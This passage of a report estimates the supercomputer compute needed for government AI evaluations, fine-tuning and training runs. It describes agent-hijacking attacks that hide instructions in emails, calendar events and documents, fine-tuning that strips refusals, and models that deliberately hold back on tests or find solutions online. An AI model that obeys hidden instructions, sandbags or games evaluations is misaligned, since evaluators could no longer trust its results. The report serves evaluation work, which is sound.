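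The same method gives roughly 3,000 node-hours for Aurora, using eight half-GPUs per node and assuming equally efficient software. Two 16-node jobs in the capacity queue would provide about 5,400 node-hours a week. Aurora could therefore finish the evaluation in under a week if the model ran well there, but the software for its Intel chips makes that doubtful.

On Minerva, the evaluation would occupy the whole machine for two to five days. SambaNova, which supplies one of Argonne's other inference machines, reports that users there consume about 200 billion tokens a month on agent work. The evaluation would use about as many tokens as that work does in a day and a half. ALCF could spread it over several weeks without much disruption, but an urgent evaluation would displace other users.

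### What government evaluators use

CAISI mostly needs fast access to new models. Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking on 6 November 2025, and CAISI evaluated it that month. CAISI tested another open-weight model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, in April 2026, according to NIST.

In 2025, CAISI carried out its first large evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It ran the downloaded weights on its own servers so that DeepSeek would not see its questions. NIST announced that the models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. The Secretary of Commerce used the announcement to promote American AI, so CAISI's methods are a better basis for judging the findings than the press release.

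CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, shows how quickly the number of runs in a careful test grows. In an agent hijacking attack, someone hides instructions in material the agent will read, hoping it will obey them. CAISI used 31 public attacks, four malicious tasks and three hiding places (emails, calendar events and documents). It used a separate set of examples to choose the best attack for each combination of task and hiding place before measuring the success rate. Trying every attack once in every combination takes 372 runs per model before that measurement begins.

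In July 2026, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Kimi K3 on a simulated company network. The model starts with access to the network and has to carry out a long attack that ends in stealing data. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models averaged 28.5. The steps vary in difficulty, so the ratio between two models' scores doesn't measure their relative capability. CAISI also found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

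Closed models require other arrangements, such as the Top Secret cloud in which the National Nuclear Security Administration tested Claude. Those tests were limited by the number of people who knew which answers would be dangerous. Early evaluation of the resulting filter used only a few hundred synthetic test questions, which any modern GPU server could process in minutes.

When the British government announced Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer at the University of Bristol, in 2023, it promised priority access for its AI safety testers. The machine has 5,448 Nvidia GH200 superchips, which are equivalent to about as many H100s and give it roughly half of Lux's BF16 speed. One percent of Isambard-AI could finish the example evaluation in about 15 days on the cautious estimate.

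This arrangement has clear advantages over the American one. UK AISI doesn't have to win a scientific competition before each project, and most new open-weight models already run on Nvidia chips. But Isambard-AI also uses a batch scheduler, so long agent runs face some of the same problems there as on Frontier. UK AISI still depends on agreements with developers to evaluate closed models.

None of the evaluations by CAISI and UK AISI described here is known to have used Frontier, Aurora or El Capitan. This is weak evidence about whether the machines are technically suited to this work, because the agencies publish little about the hardware they use. But it suggests that government evaluators can do important work without these supercomputers.

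### Is computing the bottleneck?

Supporters of public computing for evaluators argue that tests are too small and too rare because GPUs are expensive. In earlier tests involving simulated network attacks, UK AISI found that agents got substantially further when it raised their limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens per attempt. An evaluator who can't afford the higher limit may therefore underestimate what a well-funded attacker could do.

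More attempts would also make the results more reliable. TechInformed reports that the two best closed models completed the network attack in six and seven of ten attempts. That difference could easily be chance. It takes about 360 attempts with each model to reliably tell a true success rate of 60 percent from one of 70 percent. At 100 million tokens per attempt, that is 36 billion tokens per model. For a model the size of Kimi K2.7 Code, the GPUs would cost between $23,000 and $60,000.

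A government agency can pay that, but many university groups can't. Running the 10,000 tasks ten times on each of five model versions would cost $320,000 to $840,000 at the cloud rate, so free laboratory time would help substantially.

The opposing view is that evaluators mainly lack access to closed models, skilled staff and good tests. The costs of a single evaluation support this. If experts paid $100 an hour spend one hour writing and checking each of the 10,000 tasks, the tasks cost $1 million, about 60 times the cautious estimate for rented GPUs. Good hacking tasks usually take much longer than an hour to build, although evaluators can reuse them until the solutions leak.

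Extra computing can even hide flaws in an evaluation's design. If agents can find the solutions online, running a thousand attempts instead of ten makes the score more precise, but it still includes the cheating. Someone has to read the transcripts to find the problem and then fix the task. Access is an even harder limit, because evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, however many public GPUs they have.

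The second view is more convincing for a first test of a new model. Ten attempts at the network attack with Kimi K3, each using 100 million tokens, would need roughly 110 to 300 Lux node-hours, or at most about $5,000 of rented GPU time. Computing power becomes the main limit later, once evaluators have the weights and working tests and want to measure small differences, try many attacks or examine the model's internal calculations.

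DOE could help with staffing as well as computing. A small team may spend weeks porting an open-weight model to a laboratory machine, then have to repeat the work for the next release. If ALCF ported each major open-weight model to Minerva within days of its release, many teams could start testing without doing that work themselves.

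## Fine-tuning and training on laboratory machines

Testing a model only as its developer released it can miss what the model would do after further training. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can fine-tune it, so evaluators often need to fine-tune it too.

A model can fail a test because it refuses the task, misreads the required format or deliberately holds back. Fine-tuning helps distinguish these cases from a lack of ability. Suppose a model solves 10 percent of a set of hacking tasks. The evaluators train it briefly on correct solutions to half of the tasks and test it on the other half. If its score rises to 60 percent after a few hundred examples, it probably had most of the ability already. The training has to be short because longer training might teach the model the skill. If the score doesn't move, the model probably lacks the ability, though the evaluators may have trained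 it badly.

Evaluators also fine-tune models to test whether their safeguards still work afterward. They train the model on examples of complying with harmful requests, count how many such requests it still refuses, and check that it is still competent. An attacker could also get enough compute for this training. Training Kimi K2.7 Code on 1 billion tokens takes about 130 H100-hours, and removing refusals may need far less data.

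### Llama 405B on sixteen Frontier nodes

*Democratizing AI* (Singh, Singhania et al., 2025) describes fine-tuning models with up to 405 billion weights on Frontier to study how easily they memorise their training text, a privacy risk because that text could include personal data. The researchers trained Meta's Llama models on long Wikipedia articles, showing each model some articles once, others four times and others six times. They then gave the model the beginning of an article and checked whether it reproduced the last 50 tokens exactly.

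After six passes, models with 1 to 13 billion weights had memorised less than 1 percent of the articles, while two models with 70 billion weights had memorised 47 and 67 percent. The two larger models memorised about 5 percent after a single pass. The researchers repeated the training with a method that leaves some tokens out of the error calculation, so the model never learns a complete passage. This brought memorisation close to the level for articles outside the training set.

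A study of small models would have missed this problem, which is a good argument for testing large models directly. The result for the 405-billion-parameter model is less certain. The researchers ran it only once, and it memorised more slowly than the 70-billion-parameter models, probably because they used the same training settings for every size. An evaluator who reused settings in this way while looking for hidden abilities could wrongly conclude that a badly tuned model is harmless.

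The largest model used 16 nodes. At 16 bytes per weight, its training state needs 6.5 TB, and 16 Frontier nodes have 8.2 TB of GPU memory. Training lasted 100 steps of 128 samples each. If each sample had 2,048 tokens, the run processed 26 million tokens and required 6.4 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 40 node-hours at 30 percent utilisation. A typical discretionary award at Oak Ridge would cover several hundred such runs.

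### Adapters, full fine-tuning or reinforcement learning

These estimates for Kimi K2.7 Code assume 30 percent utilisation during training, which is near the middle of what researchers have measured on Frontier:

| Method | Lux | Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters, 1 billion tokens | 1 node for 6 hours | 6 nodes for 13 hours |
| Full fine-tuning, 1 billion tokens | 10 nodes for 1 hour | 61 nodes for 2 hours |
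| Reinforcement learning, 20,000 problems with 50 attempts each | 40 nodes for 2 weeks | 400 nodes for 9 days |

Adapters are the sensible first choice for testing safeguards, because the team wants to change the model's behavior more than its knowledge. If adapters fail, the team can use full fine-tuning to test whether the adapters' correction to the model was too small. Full fine-tuning needs many more nodes at once and about one and a half times as many node-hours.

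Reinforcement learning suits tasks that a program can check but for which nobody has written good solutions. It is also closer than full fine-tuning to how developers train agents, so it better tests what a well-funded attacker could draw out of a model. But it takes over a thousand times as much compute as full fine-tuning. If the model generates 100,000 tokens per attempt at the speed estimated earlier for Lux, generating the attempts takes about 11,000 node-hours, and training on them takes roughly 2,600 more. The total is more than twice a Genesis project's average yearly share of Lux.

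### How to split a model across GPUs

A Frontier node has eight half-GPUs and an Aurora node has twelve. No single half-GPU can hold a frontier-scale model, so engineers combine four ways of dividing the work, each of which loads a different part of the network.

In data parallelism, each group of GPUs has a complete copy of the model and works on different text. The groups exchange gradients once per step. This moves a lot of data, but much of the exchange can happen while the GPUs are still calculating, so the interconnect between nodes is often fast enough.

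Tensor parallelism divides the matrices inside each layer among several GPUs. Each GPU multiplies its own part, and all of them must combine their results before the next layer can start. Because this happens in every layer, Dash, Lyngaas and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Distributed Training on Frontier for Large Language Models*, advise keeping tensor parallelism within one node, where the links are fastest. Even within a node, when they divided the layers of a small model among more half-GPUs, the throughput of each one fell.

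Pipeline parallelism gives each node a few consecutive layers. A node passes its results only to the next one, which needs little bandwidth. But later nodes wait for the first results to arrive, and earlier nodes wait at the end. Training software reduces the waiting by cutting each batch into small pieces that follow one another through the pipeline. With $p$ stages and $m$ pieces,

$$\frac{\text{idle time}}{\text{useful time}} \approx \frac{p-1}{m}$$

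Expert parallelism places the experts of a mixture-of-experts model on different GPUs. The router may send a token to any expert, so every GPU must be able to reach every other GPU in its group. Vooturi, Kalamkar and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models*, kept each group inside one Aurora node. They found that sending every token to all twelve half-GPUs was faster than sending each token only where it was needed, because Intel's communication library handles the regular pattern much better.

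The table's figure of 61 Frontier nodes comes from such a division. The training state for one layer of Kimi K2.7 Code takes up about 270 GB, so two layers don't fit into a node's 512 GB. With one layer per node, each half-GPU holds 48 of the layer's 384 experts. The 61 nodes form a pipeline, and if each batch is split into 240 pieces, they spend a quarter as much time waiting as working. The earlier minimum of 32 nodes is based only on total memory, which a real program can rarely divide so evenly.

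### Why a bigger machine needs bigger batches

The formula for idle time explains much of the difficulty of using a whole laboratory supercomputer for one model. Dash and colleagues split a trillion-weight model into 64 pipeline stages of eight half-GPUs each, so one copy took 64 nodes. With 1,600 text sequences per copy, idle time was only about 4 percent of useful time.

All of Frontier could hold 154 such copies. If each copy processed 1,600 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, the full batch would be about 500 million tokens. The largest batch that Dash and colleagues knew of for an open model was 16 million tokens, or about 8,000 sequences. Split among 154 copies, that is about 52 sequences each, and the nodes would spend more time idle than working. Better schedules reduce the idle time but don't remove the conflict between keeping the nodes busy and limiting the batch size.

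Very large batches keep the GPUs busy but waste data. Each step adjusts the weights using an average over the batch, and beyond a certain size more text hardly improves that average. Large batches can also make training unstable. *Comparative Study of Large Language Model Architectures on Frontier* (2024) nevertheless used them, partly because Frontier's network is slow compared with those of machines built for AI.

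DOE's preference for large jobs makes this worse. Foreman, Nichols and colleagues complain in *Production Pre-Training at Scale* (2026) that it pushes projects towards using about 2,000 Aurora nodes at a time. They trained a model with 2 billion weights on 256 nodes, using 50 million tokens per step, and the same setup on 2,000 nodes would use about 390 million. The preference makes sense for simulations, but it can encourage an AI team to use too many tokens per step and train a worse model.

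### The speeds that training runs have reached

Dash and colleagues, who work mostly at Oak Ridge, reached 38 percent of Frontier's 16-bit peak when training a model with 22 billion weights, 36 percent with 175 billion and 32 percent with a trillion. The trillion-weight test lasted only ten steps, so it measured speed but did not produce a useful model.

Singh and colleagues then tested their own training software, AxoNN, on far more nodes in 2024, and they also timed about ten steps per test. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues give a more realistic figure in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025) because they trained a model on 795 billion tokens.

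| Run | Hardware | Weights | Share of 16-bit peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dash and colleagues | Frontier, up to 384 nodes | 1 trillion | 32% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier, 64 nodes | 5 billion | 41% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier, 1,024 nodes | 80 billion | 36% |
| Singh and colleagues | Frontier, 4,096 nodes | 320 billion | 22% |
| Geiping and colleagues | Frontier, 512 nodes | 3.5 billion | 27 to 33% |
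| Singh and colleagues | Alps (Switzerland), 6,144 H100s | 60 billion | 23% |
| MegaScale | commercial, 12,288 A100s | 175 billion | 55% |
| Google | commercial, over 50,000 TPUs | 32 billion | 45% |

The commercial figures come from a survey by Singh and colleagues. Google's figure is less impressive than it looks because its test used 417 million tokens per step, far more than most developers would choose when training a real model.

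Even so, commercial systems have kept much more of their speed at large scale. AMD's chips explain part of the difference. In a single large matrix multiplication, Singh and colleagues got 65 percent of the advertised speed on Frontier's AMD chips and 90 percent on an Nvidia A100. Software matters too. One kind of multiplication in their largest model ran at 6 percent of the advertised speed until they had the program time three versions and choose the fastest, which cut the calculation time per step from 30 seconds to 13.

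But the chips cannot be the whole explanation, because Alps did no better with the same software and Nvidia H100s. Alps uses the same Slingshot interconnect as Frontier, and its faster GPUs also have to wait for data to cross it.

The network also seems to have limited Geiping's run. The model repeats the same block of layers many times, so its 3.5 billion weights do about as much arithmetic as 32 billion normally would. This should suit a slow network, because the nodes exchange little data for each calculation. A single node reached 57 percent of peak, but the share fell by about half at 512 nodes. The team had to write its own data-parallel code to get around a serious problem with the interconnect.

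Feedbagel's *Azure achieves record MLPerf training time for Llama 405B using 8,192-GPU cluster* reports that a commercial cluster lost almost no speed when it grew from 7,168 to 8,192 GPUs. That is an increase of only a seventh, whereas Frontier's decline appears over at least an eightfold increase. The result still suggests that a network designed for training can hide most of its communication at a size where Frontier's network is starting to have trouble doing so.

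Evidence from Aurora is patchier. Vooturi and colleagues, who work at Intel, increased a training job from 32 to 1,024 nodes and kept around 90 percent of the speed per node. But they don't say what share of peak speed the job reached at 32 nodes, so it may have been inefficient at both sizes. ALCF (2025) reports 4.11 exaflop/s for a model with 3.5 billion weights in a protein-design project. That is at least 15 percent of the measured BF16 speed of the nodes it used, and more if it didn't use the whole machine.

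Lux is too new to have a comparable record. *Training Foundation Models on a Full-Stack AMD Platform* (2025) describes the closest precedent, in which a model called ZAYA1 was trained on 12 trillion tokens using AMD's network hardware and its MI300X chips, the generation before Lux's. The team had to write many of its own kernels, but the run shows that long pretraining on AMD hardware is possible. Much of that work should carry over to El Capitan, whose MI300A chips are closely related to the MI300X, although its network is different.

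### AuroraGPT

AuroraGPT is Argonne's main attempt to train its own language models. TechRadar's *The GPT to rule them all* described an early goal of building a model with a trillion parameters. Argonne National Laboratory (2025) presents a more gradual plan to build a series of increasingly large models, leading to one that can reason about text, images and other scientific data.

By August 2026 the project had finished models with 2 billion weights. Foreman (2026) reports in *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* that one of them had trained on 7.77 trillion tokens using 256 nodes. Two versions with 20 billion weights were still training and had covered 13 and 3 percent of their planned text.

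In an attempt to train a model with 80 billion weights, three methods of updating the weights broke down within 14 steps, apparently because some calculations exceeded what BF16 could handle in such wide matrices. Foreman's remedy is to raise the learning rate more slowly and limit the size of each update.

The completed run on 7.77 trillion tokens took about 9.3 × 10^22 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, 256 nodes could do this in just over five days. Moonshot used over 60 times as much compute for pretraining up to Kimi K2.5, and xAI used more than 5,000 times as much for Grok 4. The recurrent model on Frontier took perhaps 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP, which is still tiny by commercial standards.

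These runs are small partly because the teams are still learning to use the machines. Argonne's software also changes often. Foreman's group uses its own version of a PyTorch training program and merged changes from the original 46 times in seven weeks. After each merge, the group runs 50 training steps and checks that the results match the old ones exactly.

Vooturi and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model with 7 billion weights on Aurora, using 4 trillion tokens. It averaged 67.0 percent on nine benchmarks, compared with 68.5 percent for a model of the same design that the Allen Institute for AI had trained for somewhat longer on the same text. Aurora's Intel hardware and software can evidently train a small model properly. The team also trained a model with 220 billion weights, but on only 100 billion tokens, so that run provides little evidence of whether a long run at that size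 would succeed.

### When a node fails

In most large training runs, all nodes work in step, so one failed node stops the job. If each node fails once a year on average, $N$ nodes have about $N$ failures a year in total. A job on all 9,856 nodes of Frontier would then stop about every 53 minutes.

Meta logged a similar failure rate while training Llama 3. According to Foreman, Meta's 16,000 H100s had 419 failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. With eight GPUs per server, each server failed roughly once in 260 days. Automatic systems handled 99 percent of the failures. Training Meta's earlier OPT model on about 1,000 A100s had required 35 manual restarts in two months.

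At Meta's failure rate for Llama 3, a 512-node job would stop every 12 hours. Foreman and colleagues lost more than five jobs on 256 or 512 Aurora nodes in two weeks. They don't give the total running time, so Aurora could be either more or less reliable than Meta's cluster. The clearer difference was in recovery. When a node broke a few hours into a job at Argonne, the team could lose the rest of its time slot and have to queue again.

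The team now requests 522 nodes for a job that needs 512 and keeps ten as spares. If a node breaks, a program finds it, replaces it and restarts the training. Some failures are harder to detect because the job stops making progress without reporting an error. On 23 May 2026, a job stopped producing output after 37 steps, and the program stopped it 30 minutes later. Nothing in the log showed which node was at fault, so the program replaced the job's first node by default and restarted the job within seconds. The job completed another 259 steps before its time ran out.

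Restarting is only useful if the team has saved a recent checkpoint. Saving more often loses less work in a failure but interrupts training more. If each save stops training for a time $C$ and failures come every $M$ on average, the best interval between saves is

$$T = \sqrt{2CM}$$

At this interval, the time spent saving equals the expected lost work. For Llama 3, a save time of 2.5 seconds and a failure every three hours give an interval of about four minutes. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* gives the same interval and estimates the loss at around 1 percent of utilisation.

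Each checkpoint of AuroraGPT's 20-billion-weight model is 232 GB and stops training for 24 seconds. With a failure every three hours, the best interval between checkpoints is 12 minutes, and saving checkpoints and redoing lost work together take nearly 7 percent of the run's time. Copying the data to ordinary memory first and writing it to disk in the background reduces the pause to 5.4 seconds and the total to about 3 percent. An early version of this method crashed jobs because the background writing competed with training for the same network.

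Vooturi and colleagues keep two checkpoints and overwrite the older one each time, so a crash during saving cannot destroy both. They also check every node for invalid numbers, since a faulty node sometimes keeps running and would otherwise spread its errors to the whole model.

Recovery time is a bigger concern for a job on all of Frontier. If each failure took five minutes to find and repair, the job would lose another 9 percent of its time. A silent failure that went unnoticed for 30 minutes would use up more than half the usual time between failures. Starting a large job is also slow. On 4,096 Aurora nodes, Foreman and colleagues needed over 12 minutes to copy the software and another three to reach the first training step.

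The most dangerous faults let training continue. One AuroraGPT model seemed to be learning for 17,400 steps because its training error looked reasonable, but it scored no better than chance on a science test. The team had stored the main copy of the weights in BF16, a 16-bit format. Some weights started at exactly 1, where the smallest change BF16 can represent is several hundred times as large as a typical update, so rounding erased every update to them. With a 32-bit copy, a larger model's score on the same test rose from 27 to 44 percent within 800 steps.

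Before fine-tuning a model to bring out a dangerous ability, an evaluator can guard against such faults by training it on a harmless skill it is known to learn easily.

### How long a frontier training run would take

Grok 4's training took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 30 percent utilisation, all of Frontier would need

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{26}}{0.3 \times 1.51 \times 10^{19}} \approx 1.1 \times 10^{8}\text{ seconds}$$

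or three and a half years. This is optimistic, since Singh and colleagues reached only 22 percent on less than half of the machine. At 22 percent it would take nearly five years.

| Computing time | FLOP at 30 percent utilisation in BF16 | Needed to match Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|
| All of Frontier for a year | 1.4 × 10^26 | 3.5 years |
| All of Lux's node-hours for a year | 7.6 × 10^25 | 6.6 years |
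| Lux's minimum purchase | 3.8 × 10^24 | 132 purchases |
| All of Solstice for a year, if DOE builds it | 2.4 × 10^27 | 11 weeks |

The Lux figures use the 3.5 million node-hours that OLCF expects to provide each year. FP8 could halve the times for Lux and Solstice if utilisation stayed the same. Nobody has published utilisation figures for a large training run on either machine, so 30 percent is a guess based on Frontier.

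Although the minimum purchase on Lux provides only a small share of the computing used to train Grok 4, it provides almost two thirds of what Moonshot used for pretraining up to Kimi K2.5, and 40 times as much as AuroraGPT's longest run. A consortium with $2 million could train a respectable model of its own, although the model would be far behind the best.

A three-and-a-half-year training run on Frontier would make no sense, even if DOE stopped all other work on the machine. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they would be about 280 times as large when the Frontier run ended as when it began. Solstice is the only machine in the table that could finish the same run within months, but the largest training runs are probably already well past that size.

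### Do scientific models need this scale?

DOE's scientists could reply that they have no reason to repeat Grok 4, because a model that predicts the behaviour of a fusion plasma doesn't need skills in writing or law. DOE's *Transformational AI and Data* argues that companies are unlikely to supply the open and carefully tested models that science needs. ModCon, the group of laboratories, companies and universities that develops AI models for the Genesis Mission, started with 16 teams (Corley, 2026, *ModCon and AmSC Interconnections*). Argonne National Laboratory's *ModCon* describes projects on the power grid, combustion, particle accelerators and nuclear reactors.

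The best evidence for this view is *AstroMLab 3* (2024), which describes training Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on astronomy papers. The resulting model matched OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o on astronomy questions. The main training run used 184 Frontier nodes for ten hours, or 1,840 node-hours, which would fit easily into a discretionary award.

However, Meta had already paid for the expensive part, pretraining Llama. The comparison model also dates from 2024, and general models have improved greatly since. A specialised text model may need retraining every time a better open-weight model comes out. The case for training specialised models is stronger for fusion measurements or X-ray images, because commercial developers have much less of that data and less reason to collect it.

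DOE researchers use commercial models as well as specialised ones. Corley reports that at a ModCon event in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Code trained a small image classifier on an Argonne supercomputer from a researcher's one-sentence request. Another agent moved a scientific program from Frontier to an Argonne machine and fixed six errors in the process. A commercial model did the general reasoning, and the laboratory supplied the data and the computer. For most science, this division of work is a better use of public money than trying to build a rival to Claude.

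Training a small model doesn't meet the needs of people who study the safety of large ones. A small astronomy model can't show whether a frontier-scale model hides its abilities, just as the small Llama models gave almost no sign of how much the large ones would memorise. Researchers can do much of this safety work by fine-tuning open-weight models on a few dozen nodes. But to study how a behaviour develops during pretraining, they need either a frontier-scale run of their own or a developer willing to share its checkpoints.
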